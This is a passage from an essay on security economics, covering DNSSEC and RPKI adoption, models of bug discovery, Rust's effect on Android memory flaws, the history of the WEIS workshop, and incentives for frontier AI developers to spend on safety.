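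Twenty years later, DNSSEC is still rare. Whisper Security, a vendor, found signatures on 4.7% of 209 million names in .com and other generic domains. In September 2026, about 10% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names, and 0.54% were validated end to end, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). The 0.54% figure understates the protection, because the resolver checks signatures even when the user's device doesn't ask for them.

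The Netherlands is an exception. By February 2023 about 60% of .nl names used DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% of .com names later that year. APNIC Labs, which measures internet use, says incentives, including financial ones, appear to be the reason. Even small financial incentives can work because hosting companies manage many names. If a registry takes 30 cents a year off the price of each signed name, a company with 100,000 names can save €30,000 a year by signing them all with the same software.

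Dutch companies might have signed more names anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that the payments worked. But a shortage of engineers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle elsewhere. An analysis on CircleID found that the largest cloud companies signed 20.4% of their names, while governments outside the United States, with far fewer engineers, signed over a third.

Many domain owners have sensible reasons not to sign their domains with DNSSEC. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment*, point out that signing a domain makes it unreachable for some people whose resolvers are faulty. The spread of HTTPS has also made DNSSEC less valuable, because a browser will usually detect that an impostor's server has no valid certificate. Low adoption may therefore be partly a reasonable choice rather than underinvestment. DNSSEC would still help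 against an attacker who sends forged DNS answers to a certificate authority to trick it into issuing a genuine certificate for somebody else's site.

A related standard, DANE, would have let sites prove their identity through DNSSEC instead of ordinary certificates. Browser makers had little reason to support it until sites used it, and sites gained nothing from using it until browsers supported it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because an established authority vouched for its certificates, so existing browsers accepted them immediately.

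Automation may soon provide a better test of what limits DNSSEC adoption. Some national registries already automate it, but APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) explains that .com, with 159.4 million names, can't do so until ICANN approves. If many .com owners start signing their names once it is automated, without being paid to, the effort of setting up DNSSEC was probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of a reward.

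### Signed routes

Networks announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. A network that wrongly announces somebody else's block can draw that block's traffic to itself. RPKI lets the holder of a block sign a statement naming the network that may announce it, usually at little cost. The statement protects the holder only if other networks reject announcements that contradict it, and part of the work of rejecting them benefits holders with whom those networks have no dealings.

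RPKI has nonetheless spread much further than DNSSEC. By May 2024, just over half of the IPv4 routes in the global routing table had a valid signed statement. TinyFish, an AI company, argues in an article that routing had no equivalent of Chrome, which had about 54% of the browser market and could penalise every unencrypted site at once. No single company had that power over routing, but several of the largest carriers began rejecting invalid routes around 2020. False announcements spread much less far when these carriers reject them, so a few dozen networks can protect most of the others.

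RPKI checks only which network a route ends at, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be a stop on the way there. Another standard, BGPsec, lets every network along the route sign its part, but it gives full protection only when all of them take part. A network that adopts it today pays for new equipment and gains almost nothing, and very few have done so.

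## Software bugs: bad incentives or intrinsic difficulty

A website owner who neglected HTTPS left a known protection unused. Software vendors face a harder task, since they have to remove flaws that nobody has found yet. Some researchers think vendors could write much safer code but lack a reason to. Others think nobody can secure complex software against determined attackers at an acceptable cost.

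### Where the two sides disagree

Anderson mostly blamed incentives, tracing insecure products to the rewards for shipping early. Butler Lampson (2009), a computer scientist at Microsoft, also blamed economics. He argued that nobody knows the cost of security or of going without it, so users sensibly care little about security and vendors have no incentive to make it easy to use. Schneier (2023), in *What Will It Take?*, added that economic incentives won't change until voters demand change, which they will do only if they believe in a better alternative.

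The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko took the second view. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he wrote that half a century of experience had shown people to be "incapable of building secure systems". He also doubted that people could live with secure systems, because they want more flexibility than formal rules allow. If a hospital's computers enforced every access rule, for example, a nurse might be unable to open the record of a patient who had just arrived on her ward.

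The two sides are closer than they seem, because both accept that some flaws are unavoidable. Lampson also called secure systems "complicated, hence imperfect", and Anderson granted in an interview, TechRadar's *Security and your mother's Linux box*, that big, complex software always contains bugs. Lampson and Anderson disagree with Odlyzko about how many flaws vendors could prevent at a lower cost than the harm those flaws cause.

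Lampson also used "economics" more broadly than Anderson did. He thought the main burden of security was the time users spend on passwords, warnings and workarounds. A user who bore every loss herself would still have to spend that time, so part of what Lampson called economics is the difficulty of making security convenient.

### A million bugs

Anderson himself gave one of the best-known arguments that security is difficult. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

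If a program has *N* bugs and each takes *M* hours to find on average, somebody who tests for *t* hours finds about *Nt*/*M* of them, as long as *t* is much smaller than *M*. Paddy therefore finds one bug a year and Brian finds about 10,000. The chance that Brian's testing time *T* has turned up Paddy's particular bug is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/*M*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01) ≈ 1%

Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10% instead. Those figures don't follow from his own inputs, because they would require Brian to test for 100 million hours a year. The correct figures strengthen his argument.

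After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian knows each of them with a probability of roughly 10%. The chance that he knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. Brian would need 693 million hours of testing to have a 50% chance of knowing any particular one of Paddy's bugs, which is 693,000 times as many hours as Paddy spent in his first year.

This is a technical argument inside an economic paper, since nothing in the formula depends on who pays.

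Anderson considered several ways out of this problem. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 times as many hours to find one, but he could get them from volunteers or by trading bugs with other attackers. A better hope is a single fix that removes many bugs at once, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program). If it removed half the bugs, it would halve the number Paddy finds. Brian would need 69 years of testing to achieve the same reduction.

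Vendors could also keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, but Anderson didn't expect them to, because they need to attract outside developers. Defenders may have a reason to leave a bug unfixed too. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw gets credit for using it to spy, but rarely learns of the foreign attacks it could have prevented by reporting the flaw.

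The model assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, Paddy and Brian will both tend to find those first, and Brian's work will protect the army better than the formula suggests.

### Do bugs run out?

A vendor that keeps paying to fix bugs will eventually have a safer product if the fixes noticeably reduce the number that remain. Otherwise, even a vendor that bears every loss the bugs cause has little reason to keep looking for them.

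In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government database of reported flaws to test whether people found fewer flaws as a system aged. None of the four systems he tested (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) showed a clear decline. Pooling all his data, which exaggerates any decline, suggested that people find half of the flaws in about 2.5 years, but he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery.

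Rescorla therefore questioned whether people should publish flaws that nobody seems to be exploiting. Let *p* be the probability that criminals would find the flaw themselves. In his model, publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (harm from secret attacks + harm after publication) > harm after publication

Suppose attackers would do €100,000 of harm after a flaw is published, plus €25,000 beforehand if they found it first and used it secretly. Publishing is then worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 80%. In 2004 Rescorla knew of no good evidence that publication pushes vendors to write better code, so he left that effect out. His result is therefore about the value of removing individual flaws, not vendors' incentives.

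Ozment and Schechter had better data and found more encouraging results. In *Milk or Wine*, they studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 flaws, reported over 7.5 years, to the versions that introduced them. The first version they studied already contained 62% of these flaws. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

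The decline was slow, though. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the older flaws, and a statistical model suggested that about a third were still there at the end. The fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people fixing flaws at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so counts of flaws may partly measure effort.

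*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the earlier study of OpenBSD to 22 years and found that the system had continued to become more secure. Firefox had also become more secure over nine years, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors in either project. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, compared many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs, although individual projects had strong trends.

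Some projects therefore seem to run out of bugs, but only over years, and new code adds more. Progress varies a lot between projects, which fits the incentive explanation. But incentives can't explain why OpenBSD's developers, who cared a lot about security, still needed years to make progress.

### Flaws in how programs use memory

Changing the programming language can prevent a whole class of bugs, much like the single fix Anderson hoped for. Programs written in C or C++ can read and write the computer's memory with few automatic checks. Suppose a program reserves space for a 20-character name and an attacker sends 200 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 180 overwrite whatever is next to the name in memory. That may include the address of the next instruction, which would let the attacker make the program run code of her choice. Another common mistake is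 to keep using memory after the program has released it for something else.

*Memory-safe* languages prevent most such mistakes. Java, which appeared in 1995, does so partly by checking the program while it runs, but it gives programmers less control than they need for the core of an operating system. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, makes most of its checks before the program runs and gives programmers control similar to that of C++.

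This makes memory flaws a good test of the two explanations. Odlyzko himself told Communications of the ACM that people knew how to eliminate buffer overruns, the kind of flaw in the example, but had not done so.

Google has prioritized memory safety in new Android code since 2019. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 that year to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%. In *Rust in Android*, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025) put the share below 20% for 2025, using nearly final data from November. His chart shows it above 70% until 2021 and lower in every year since.

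Memory flaws fell as a share of the total partly because other flaws increased. In 2019, 223 memory flaws were 76% of about 293 flaws, which leaves 70 of other kinds. In 2024, 50 memory flaws would have been 24% of about 208, which leaves 158. If both sets of figures count flaws in the same way, the total fell by only about 30%. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaws as memory flaws became scarcer. The number of memory flaws is therefore a better measure of what Google achieved than their share.

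### A new language or new priorities?

Nobody made Google pay for more of its users' losses during this period, but security improved after a new tool arrived. This is evidence for the difficulty explanation.

Rust does seem to reduce memory-safety flaws. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. The comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if they eventually found 100 such flaws in the Rust code, its rate would be only a fiftieth of the older code's.

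Rust also saved Google time. Changes written in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than similar-sized changes in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same people wrote in both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain much of this. But they may have chosen Rust for the tasks that suited it best, and Google is reporting on its own project.

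Lampson thought that security got in the way of other things people wanted, including features and early release. But a vendor that saves time by writing safer code has a reason to do it even if it never pays for a breach.

But Rust was free for every vendor to use, and Google still had to decide to train its developers and adapt its systems. Google's other defences helped too. Android's memory allocator, the component that allots memory to programs, would have stopped attackers from exploiting the one Rust flaw even if that flaw had reached users.

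A project's priorities can also affect how many flaws its code has, even without a change of programming language. Shi and colleagues found almost ten times as many flaws per line in Firefox as in OpenBSD, although both relied heavily on C or C++. Some of this gap must come from their different jobs, since a browser constantly handles data from strangers. In *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, Collicutt found that the share of security bugs that were memory mistakes was less than half as large for OpenBSD as for Microsoft or Mozilla. He suggested that OpenBSD's way of working might be the reason, but warned that his analysis was too small to be sure.

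Google mostly left its old code in place instead of rewriting it. If the yearly number of memory flaws that people find in old code halved every 2.5 years and developers added no new ones, it would fall from 223 in 2019 to about 56 in 2024, which is close to what happened. The match may be partly luck, because developers continued to write some C++, but it suggests that preventing new flaws while the old ones dwindled could explain most of the fall.

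Google probably couldn't have achieved this as cheaply without a language like Rust, so the language deserves much of the credit. But the result also required Google's priorities, which led it to use Rust early and widely.

### When searching becomes cheap

AI systems can now look for flaws, which makes searching easier for both attackers and defenders. Under Anderson's model, this could help attackers first and defenders later. The table shows the results after a year if AI multiplies the value of every hour that Paddy and Brian spend searching, assuming the vendor immediately fixes every bug Brian finds.

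| Value of an hour | Bugs Paddy finds | Bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 95,000 | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 632,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | Nearly all | Almost none |

At first Paddy finds more bugs while Brian still misses most of them. Once Brian has found nearly all the bugs, Paddy has almost none left to use. But in the last row, the vendor would have to fix almost a million bugs in a year. If it could fix only half of them, Paddy would still have about 500. Anderson joked that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would stop reading them, and AI makes that problem more realistic.

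A 2026 case suggests that different searchers may find the same flaws far more often than Anderson's model assumes. In a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI gave the security company Trail of Bits access to its AI models to look for flaws in open-source software, including dnsmasq, a small networking program common in home routers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on the discussion forum Hacker News, its tool independently found code patterns matching four of six flaws that dnsmasq's developers later fixed. In Anderson's model, Brian had only a 1% chance of knowing Paddy's bug.

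This evidence comes from one program and a company's description of its own tool, and a suspicious pattern isn't yet a working attack. If such overlap is common, though, fixing the flaws that AI finds also takes them away from attackers. The overlap would also raise *p* in Rescorla's formula, which strengthens the case for publishing flaws. Keeping a flaw secret gives less protection when an attacker can run a similar tool.

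A vendor with paid staff can hire more people to fix flaws as reports increase, but volunteers who maintain free software often can't. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 AI-generated reports, each takes an hour to check, and ten describe real flaws. She spends ten hours checking reports for every real flaw she finds, before she has fixed anything. The people who send the reports lose almost none of this time, so they have too little reason to check them first. A company that pays to find flaws but not to fix them could therefore leave her with more work than she can handle.

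Fixing a flaw in dnsmasq makes a router's owner safer only once the manufacturer has passed on the new version and the router has installed it. One forum member had removed dnsmasq from all his machines because it had so many flaws in 2025 and 2026, but most people can't remove it from a router.

The dnsmasq case doesn't show whether patching kept pace with discovery in 2026 or how much each flaw cost to find. Better evidence would be how many confirmed flaws remain unfixed and how long users stay exposed after a fix comes out.

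### Is insecurity cheaper than the cure?

Odlyzko thought people should accept insecure systems and find ways to live with them. In a 2019 essay, *Cybersecurity is not very important*, he wrote that the "bean counters" whom experts blamed for neglecting security had been right (quoted on the blog barnoldlaw, 2019). He wrote in the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, that the world is doing well and has suffered none of the predicted digital catastrophes.

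He argues that the physical world limits the damage. Anybody can forge a signature on a fax, but a single forgery seldom does serious harm because phone calls, meetings and bank transfers usually accompany the document. Electronic voting machines are suspect, but a paper record of each vote lets officials check the result. Attackers also make mistakes, especially when a large crime requires many helpers.

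Odlyzko recommended that engineers "build dirty", using many different components and recording what happens in each. Attackers would find such a system harder to explore and would struggle to hide what they had done. It could also be harder to repair, though he hoped to avoid that by keeping the source code clean and disguising only the version people run.

This helps explain why companies left well-known protections unused. Odlyzko said that standard measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks, but that companies hadn't considered them important enough. Lampson (2004) had similarly written in *Computer Security in the Real World* that people judge from experience how little security they can get away with, and that there had been little damage so far.

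An accountant who correctly counts a company's losses may still misjudge the losses to society as a whole. The world economy kept growing despite NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Economic growth therefore can't show whether spending another euro on protection would prevent more than a euro of losses.

Odlyzko also conceded that companies which lost huge amounts of personal data had misjudged the risk, and that a devastating attack would surely come some day. He expected that only well-resourced groups could launch one. That becomes less likely to hold as AI makes flaws easier to find, because attackers will need fewer skilled helpers who might make mistakes.

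### How much each explanation can claim

Bad incentives can explain most of the insecurity that comes from not using cheap, well-known protections. Large programs still have flaws after a vendor has adopted the best tools available, and the difficulty of writing software without bugs can explain most of these. Many flaws can remain even when developers make security a priority, as OpenBSD shows.

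Rust has made memory flaws less a matter of difficulty and more a matter of incentives. Before Rust, the maker of an operating system could avoid most of them only by giving up speed or control. A vendor that starts a similar project in C++ today has a weaker excuse. In a product like Android as it was in 2019, up to three quarters of security flaws may now be avoidable over time, although the same parties still bear the losses.

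Insecurity can't be divided into fixed shares caused by bad incentives and by intrinsic difficulty, because the two causes interact. In the earlier data breach example, a breach cost the firm €2 million and outsiders another €6 million. The table shows how likely a breach is, and how much the firm spends on security, when the firm minimises its own costs.

| | Firm pays only its own €2 million | Firm pays the whole €8 million |
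|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 15.8% (spends €216,000) | 7.9% (spends €532,000) |
| Tools four times as effective | 7.9% (spends €133,000) | 4.0% (spends €291,000) |

Better tools reduce the chance of a breach exactly as much as full liability does, at a quarter of the cost. Poor tools and poor incentives are therefore both valid explanations for the original 15.8% chance of a breach.

Incentives also affect whether anybody develops the better tools. The firm that pays only its own losses would save €241,000 in combined spending and expected losses by switching to them. The fully liable firm would save €557,000, so it would pay more than twice as much for them.

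## How security economics became a research community

People had blamed markets for insecure computers at least a decade before anybody organised research on the subject. In 1991 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a report with a chapter called "Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well". The chapter, which Anderson summarises on his *Economics and Security Resource Page*, blamed fast technical change, slow government action and export controls. It also blamed buyers' ignorance of the risks and their very limited recourse against vendors of faulty software. The last two complaints are close to the lemons and liability arguments that researchers developed later.

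Over the next ten years, several people worked on parts of the problem, mostly separately. Anderson studied cash-machine fraud. Varian wrote about markets for personal information in 1996, and Odlyzko argued in 1998 that Microsoft's software and the Internet were hard to use because both had succeeded by appealing to developers at least as much as to users. At Harvard, the computer scientist Jean Camp and the economist Catherine Wolfram treated security flaws as a kind of pollution that firms could trade. In Maryland, Gordon and Loeb looked for economic research on how much to spend on security and were surprised to find little. They heard of Anderson's 2001 paper only when their own was under review.

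Camp, in *The State of Economics of Information Security*, describes a "nearly simultaneous and completely uncoordinated" start to the field at four institutions. One was Carnegie Mellon, where a team that handled security incidents had proposed a way to assess risk. Anderson himself rejected the common claim that his paper started the field.

### What each discipline was missing

In May 2000 Anderson had dinner with Varian during a security conference in California, and afterwards they talked for about an hour in Varian's parked car. Anderson was still puzzled that British banks spent more on security than American ones, and Varian recognised this as moral hazard.

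Varian had a puzzle too: why people didn't buy enough antivirus software. Anderson explained that from about 1997 viruses had increasingly attacked other people instead of damaging the owner's files, as he later recalled in *An Interview with Ross Anderson* (Yost, 2015). An economist could see that this gave owners less reason to buy protection, but he needed an engineer to tell him that viruses had changed. Anderson had studied economics only at night school, for his banking exams, and the course was all about national accounts.

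Economists and engineers still lacked data. In the Internet's early years they had few real attacks to study, so engineers assumed an attacker who could intercept and alter every message. After the dotcom boom many criminals came online, and researchers could count what they did. At the 2004 workshop, Rescorla and Rahul Telang debated whether to publish software flaws. The answer depended on how bugs were distributed in real software, so Ozment, a student of Anderson's, collected bug reports and presented results the next year.

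For the 2012 study of the cost of cybercrime, Anderson could recruit people who had already measured spam sales, infected computers and insurance. Ten years earlier, he would have had almost no such work to build on.

Psychologists joined later. Models of rational consumers couldn't explain why people said they valued their privacy and then gave it away. Varian's doctoral student Alessandro Acquisti brought behavioural economics to the first workshop, and in 2008 he, Anderson and Schneier started a separate meeting on security and human behaviour.

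### The first workshop

Anderson spent part of a sabbatical at Berkeley in the autumn of 2001. He and Varian searched the web for isolated articles that applied economics to security and invited their authors to a workshop. It cost almost nothing, because Varian was dean of the university's information school and could provide a hall, and nearly everyone paid for their own travel.

Anderson's recollections of the workshop differ from the records on its date and attendance. In *Security Economics – A Personal Perspective* (2012), he dated it to June 2002, but the programme, WEIS's *Workshop on Economics and Information Security* (2002), gives 16 and 17 May. The call for participation, which Hettinga (2002) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list under the same title, limited attendance to about 30 to 35. Anderson later recalled around 45 people. The organisers may have admitted more than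 planned, or he may have overestimated.

The programme's seven sessions covered subjects such as liability, metrics and the best level of investment. One was already called "History of security economics". The nine-member committee included Camp, Gordon, Loeb, Odlyzko and Schneier, so most of the people who had been working separately now had a shared project.

### From 2006 to 2026

The 2002 programme doesn't list individual papers, so the fifth workshop (Cambridge, 2006) is easier to compare with the 25th (Berkeley, June 2026). The counts below come from *WEIS 2006*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, and WEIS's *Accepted Papers* (2026). The subjects are judged from the titles alone.

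| | 2006 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of talks | 3 | 2 |
| Papers | 30 | 20 |
| Authors per paper | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Mainly about privacy or anonymity | 5 | 3 |
| About finding, disclosing or patching flaws | 3 | 1 |
| Gordon–Loeb model in the title | 1 | 2 |
| Ransomware in the title | 0 | 1 |
| Generative AI in the title | 0 | 1 |

Both workshops had ten papers a day, so the lower total reflects a shorter meeting. That total is poor evidence that the field has shrunk, because researchers can also publish elsewhere.

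The subjects of the early and recent workshops overlap a lot, but researchers now have more to measure. At the 2005 workshop Rainer Böhme asked why insurers weren't selling the billions of dollars of cyber cover a year that optimists had predicted in 2002. One later answer was that insurers became interested once breach disclosure laws had made losses large enough. In 2026 people from the insurance broker Marsh and the insurer At-Bay sat on a panel about how they use measurements of cyber risk. Other papers that year estimated what breaches cost the public and how attacks affected companies' accounts. Researchers still work on theory too, and the first paper session at WEIS 2026 was on game theory.

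Copy protection largely disappeared as a topic. In 2002 Microsoft, Intel and others were promoting Trusted Computing, a plan to build a security chip into every PC. Anderson argued that it would do more to tie customers to Windows and Office than to keep their machines free of infection. A Microsoft executive defended the plan at the 2003 workshop, and attendance doubled, perhaps because of the publicity, Anderson thought. Researchr's contents list for a book of early workshop papers includes at least three about trusted computing or copy protection, but no title from 2006 mentions either.

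Acquisti, Moore and the Japanese researcher Kanta Matsuura had papers at both the 2006 and 2026 workshops, and Camp, who was on the original committee, chaired a session in 2026.

### Influence on policy

In 2008 Anderson, Böhme, Clayton and Moore wrote a study of security economics for ENISA, the EU's security agency. Their most prominent recommendation was a European law requiring companies to disclose breaches, like the laws in most American states. By Anderson's account, the European Commission eventually adopted the idea, and by 2012 it was in the draft of the EU's data protection regulation. That regulation, the GDPR, became law in 2016 and included a duty to report breaches.

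The timing is consistent with the study having influenced the Commission, but the Commission could have copied the American laws without reading the study. Only the Commission's own documents could show how much the study mattered. The recommendation also came before there was good evidence that such laws worked, since Romanosky and colleagues didn't publish their estimate until 2011.

Anderson says on his resource page that a second ENISA study, on how well the Internet would survive large failures, "has been adopted as European policy". The study concluded that regulation was premature and that governments should watch the problem and sponsor research, which they could do without imposing a cost on anybody.

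His claim about markets for software flaws is weaker. He told Yost that Camp's proposal for such markets led fairly quickly to iDefense and TippingPoint, companies that bought flaws. But he had also written that two start-ups were in the business by 2002, the year of the first workshop. Camp had published related ideas in 2000, so she may have inspired the start-ups or foreseen what businesspeople were already planning.

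In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, Gordon (2007) explained the economics of security spending to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. His testimony shows that legislators asked about the subject, but not that they changed anything as a result.

Governments also ignored advice, as when Britain gave the police little of its new cybersecurity money. Some measures backfired. Benjamin Edelman showed at the 2006 workshop that websites with a seal of approval from the certifier TRUSTe were more likely to be malicious than sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe didn't check strictly enough to keep them out.

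Encryption may have been disappointing in a similar way. Some American breach laws exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals a reason to encrypt. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals which adopted encryption had more breaches afterwards. Anderson suggests that encryption made staff careless. Another possible explanation is that the hospitals that expected breaches were the first to buy encryption.

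### Why the community lasted

Anderson thought two outside events gave the field a huge boost. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to heavy spending on security, which security economists criticised, and companies began using security technology, such as Trusted Computing, to restrict their customers. Both drew attention to the field, but the workshop continued long after the argument over Trusted Computing had died down.

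According to the WEIS archive, 15 different hosts organised the first 17 workshops, so no single university had to pay for the meeting indefinitely. Younger researchers soon helped run it. Acquisti, a student speaker in 2002, co-chaired the 2007 workshop. WEIS's *Previous Workshops* (2022) lists online meetings in 2020 and 2021.

The rules of the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) suit people from different disciplines. Under its *Call for Papers* (2026), authors can use whatever format is normal in their field, and the workshop doesn't publish refereed proceedings, so an economist who presents there can still send the paper to a journal. Authors can also submit revised papers to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity*.

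Jobs probably mattered more than grants. Anderson estimated in 2015 that 30 or 40 American universities had business schools dedicated to the computer industry, which were natural employers for security economists. Europe had few, and its community was much smaller. Twelve of the first 17 workshops were in the United States, which fits his account. Large American government grants arrived only around 2010, after the workshop had met for eight years, so they can't explain how it got started. British funding was patchier, and one centre at Bath and Bristol struggled when its leading researcher left.

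Regulators and companies also kept asking questions that the researchers could answer with data, such as whether breach laws work or which internet providers have the most infected customers. It is hard to say which of these conditions was essential without comparing security economics with a similar field that died out.

### Do economists of AI safety have the same conditions?

They have meetings, but no single one has the role WEIS had. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) announced a December 2025 meeting in San Diego on the world after AI systems match people at most tasks. The draft programme included the economist Anton Korinek and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting in Berkeley as the third in its series.

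Other researchers hold workshops under different names. Holliday's *Call for Submissions* (2025) invited papers for a February 2026 workshop in Paris on social choice and its use in AI ethics and safety. Social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. EC'26's *Workshops* (2026) lists ten half-day workshops at a conference on economics and computation, including one on game theory and large language models.

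Some meetings of economists and AI researchers have a broader subject than safety. *The 2026 ESIF Economics and AI+ML Meeting* (Joachims, 2025) announced one for June 2026 on economics and machine learning in general.

Funding is easier to find now than it was for Anderson and Varian. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, includes economic theory and game theory among the areas it aims to support. Economists will get only part of the money because it covers all of the fund's research areas.

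Joint papers are stronger evidence of a research community than shared meetings, since people can speak at the same meeting without ever working together. In security economics, researchers from different fields began writing together early. Camp had written with an economist by 2000, and the organisers of the 2004 workshop especially encouraged papers by authors from several fields, according to Stanford CIS (2004). Announcements of AI meetings show economists and AI researchers on the same programmes, which is much weaker evidence of collaboration. Counting the papers they write together each year would show whether a similar community is forming.

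The questions are also less settled. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* criticizes economists' work on AI for its uneven policy relevance and urges each researcher to ask which risk their work addresses and how.

Access to data may be the hardest condition to meet. Security researchers could learn a lot from spam traps and test purchases, without any company's permission. Outsiders can't use such methods to find out what an AI developer spends on safety. Security economists have experience getting data that companies would rather not share, but few seem to have turned to this problem yet. The only 2026 WEIS paper with generative AI in its title is about how criminals use it.

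## Frontier AI developers: safety spending under competition

A frontier AI developer may spend too little on safety for three reasons. Outsiders may suffer much of the harm if a model goes wrong. Rivals can use published safety research without paying for it. And a developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

Suppose a developer could spend €40 million and three months testing a new model. The tests would reduce expected losses by €10 million for the developer and €50 million for outsiders. Rivals would learn enough from the results to avoid another €20 million of losses. But the developer would lose €30 million of profit to those rivals while it waited. That lost profit only moves between companies, so the tests would cost society €40 million and save it €80 million (ignoring customers who have to wait for the model), but they would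 cost the developer €70 million and save it €10 million.

| Arrangement | Developer's gain from testing | Developer's cost | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | €10 million | €70 million | No |
| Liability for outsiders' losses | €60 million | €70 million | No |
| Rivals pay for what they learn | €30 million | €70 million | No |
| Every developer waits three months | €10 million | €40 million | No |
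| Liability, and every developer waits | €60 million | €40 million | Yes |

Full liability persuaded the shopkeeper with the camera, but it doesn't persuade this developer to wait, because waiting would still cost it €30 million of profit. A rule that made everybody wait would remove that cost, but the developer would still ignore the outsiders' €50 million.

### What developers spend

Published figures are too coarse to show whether real developers behave this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that OpenAI put about three quarters of its spending on compute (the computing power used to train and run models) into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. These shares include some safety work but don't separate it from research that makes models more powerful, so safety could have received 1% of the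 total or 20%.

A separate figure for safety spending would help, but only if it were carefully defined. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make the model easier to sell, so a developer could count the same work as safety or as product development. The figure alone would not prove underinvestment, because that also depends on how much harm the next million euros would prevent.

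Giving safety more compute would mean taking it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers a safety budget of 11.5%. The compute should come from capability research if research takes more than 64% of the total, and from customers if research takes less than 42%. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. This suggests that the compute should come from capability research, but the 73% also includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so research alone could be below 64%.

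### Who pays for a safer model

Many companies buy access to an AI model and build their own products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety spending when one provider sells model access to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or pay fines for these mistakes.

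The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, after which the agencies can add safety training of their own and compete for travellers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* and *k* are the amounts of safety data from the provider and the agency, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how expensive mistakes are. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general data fits an agency's work less well than the agency's own, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces mistakes. (Gordon and Loeb used a formula of the same form for security breaches.)

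The provider has a reason to invest even though the mistakes cost it nothing directly, since it can charge more for a safer model. But it has to share the gain with the agencies. Suppose €100,000 of extra training would save each of three agencies €50,000, and bargaining gives the provider half of the savings. The provider would collect only €75,000, so it wouldn't do the training, although the four companies together would be €50,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them to get it, but each negotiates its own fee, and the bargaining doesn't produce that payment.

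The agencies have the opposite problem. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. If three agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 would mean identical products) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of mistakes, each agency wants about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. Industry profit leaves out the customers, so this doesn't show that the agencies are too careful from the public's point of view. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes what customers gain from the products but not the direct harm they suffer from accidents.

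Competition between the agencies can also reduce safety, because it lowers their profits and leaves each with less to gain from cutting its costs. In the model, a legal minimum can raise safety, but one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. This limits the result considerably, because the provider's incentive comes entirely from its customers' fees. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most victims would not be customers of the provider or the agencies, so their losses would hardly affect what an agency is willing to pay.

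### The developers' case for slowing down together

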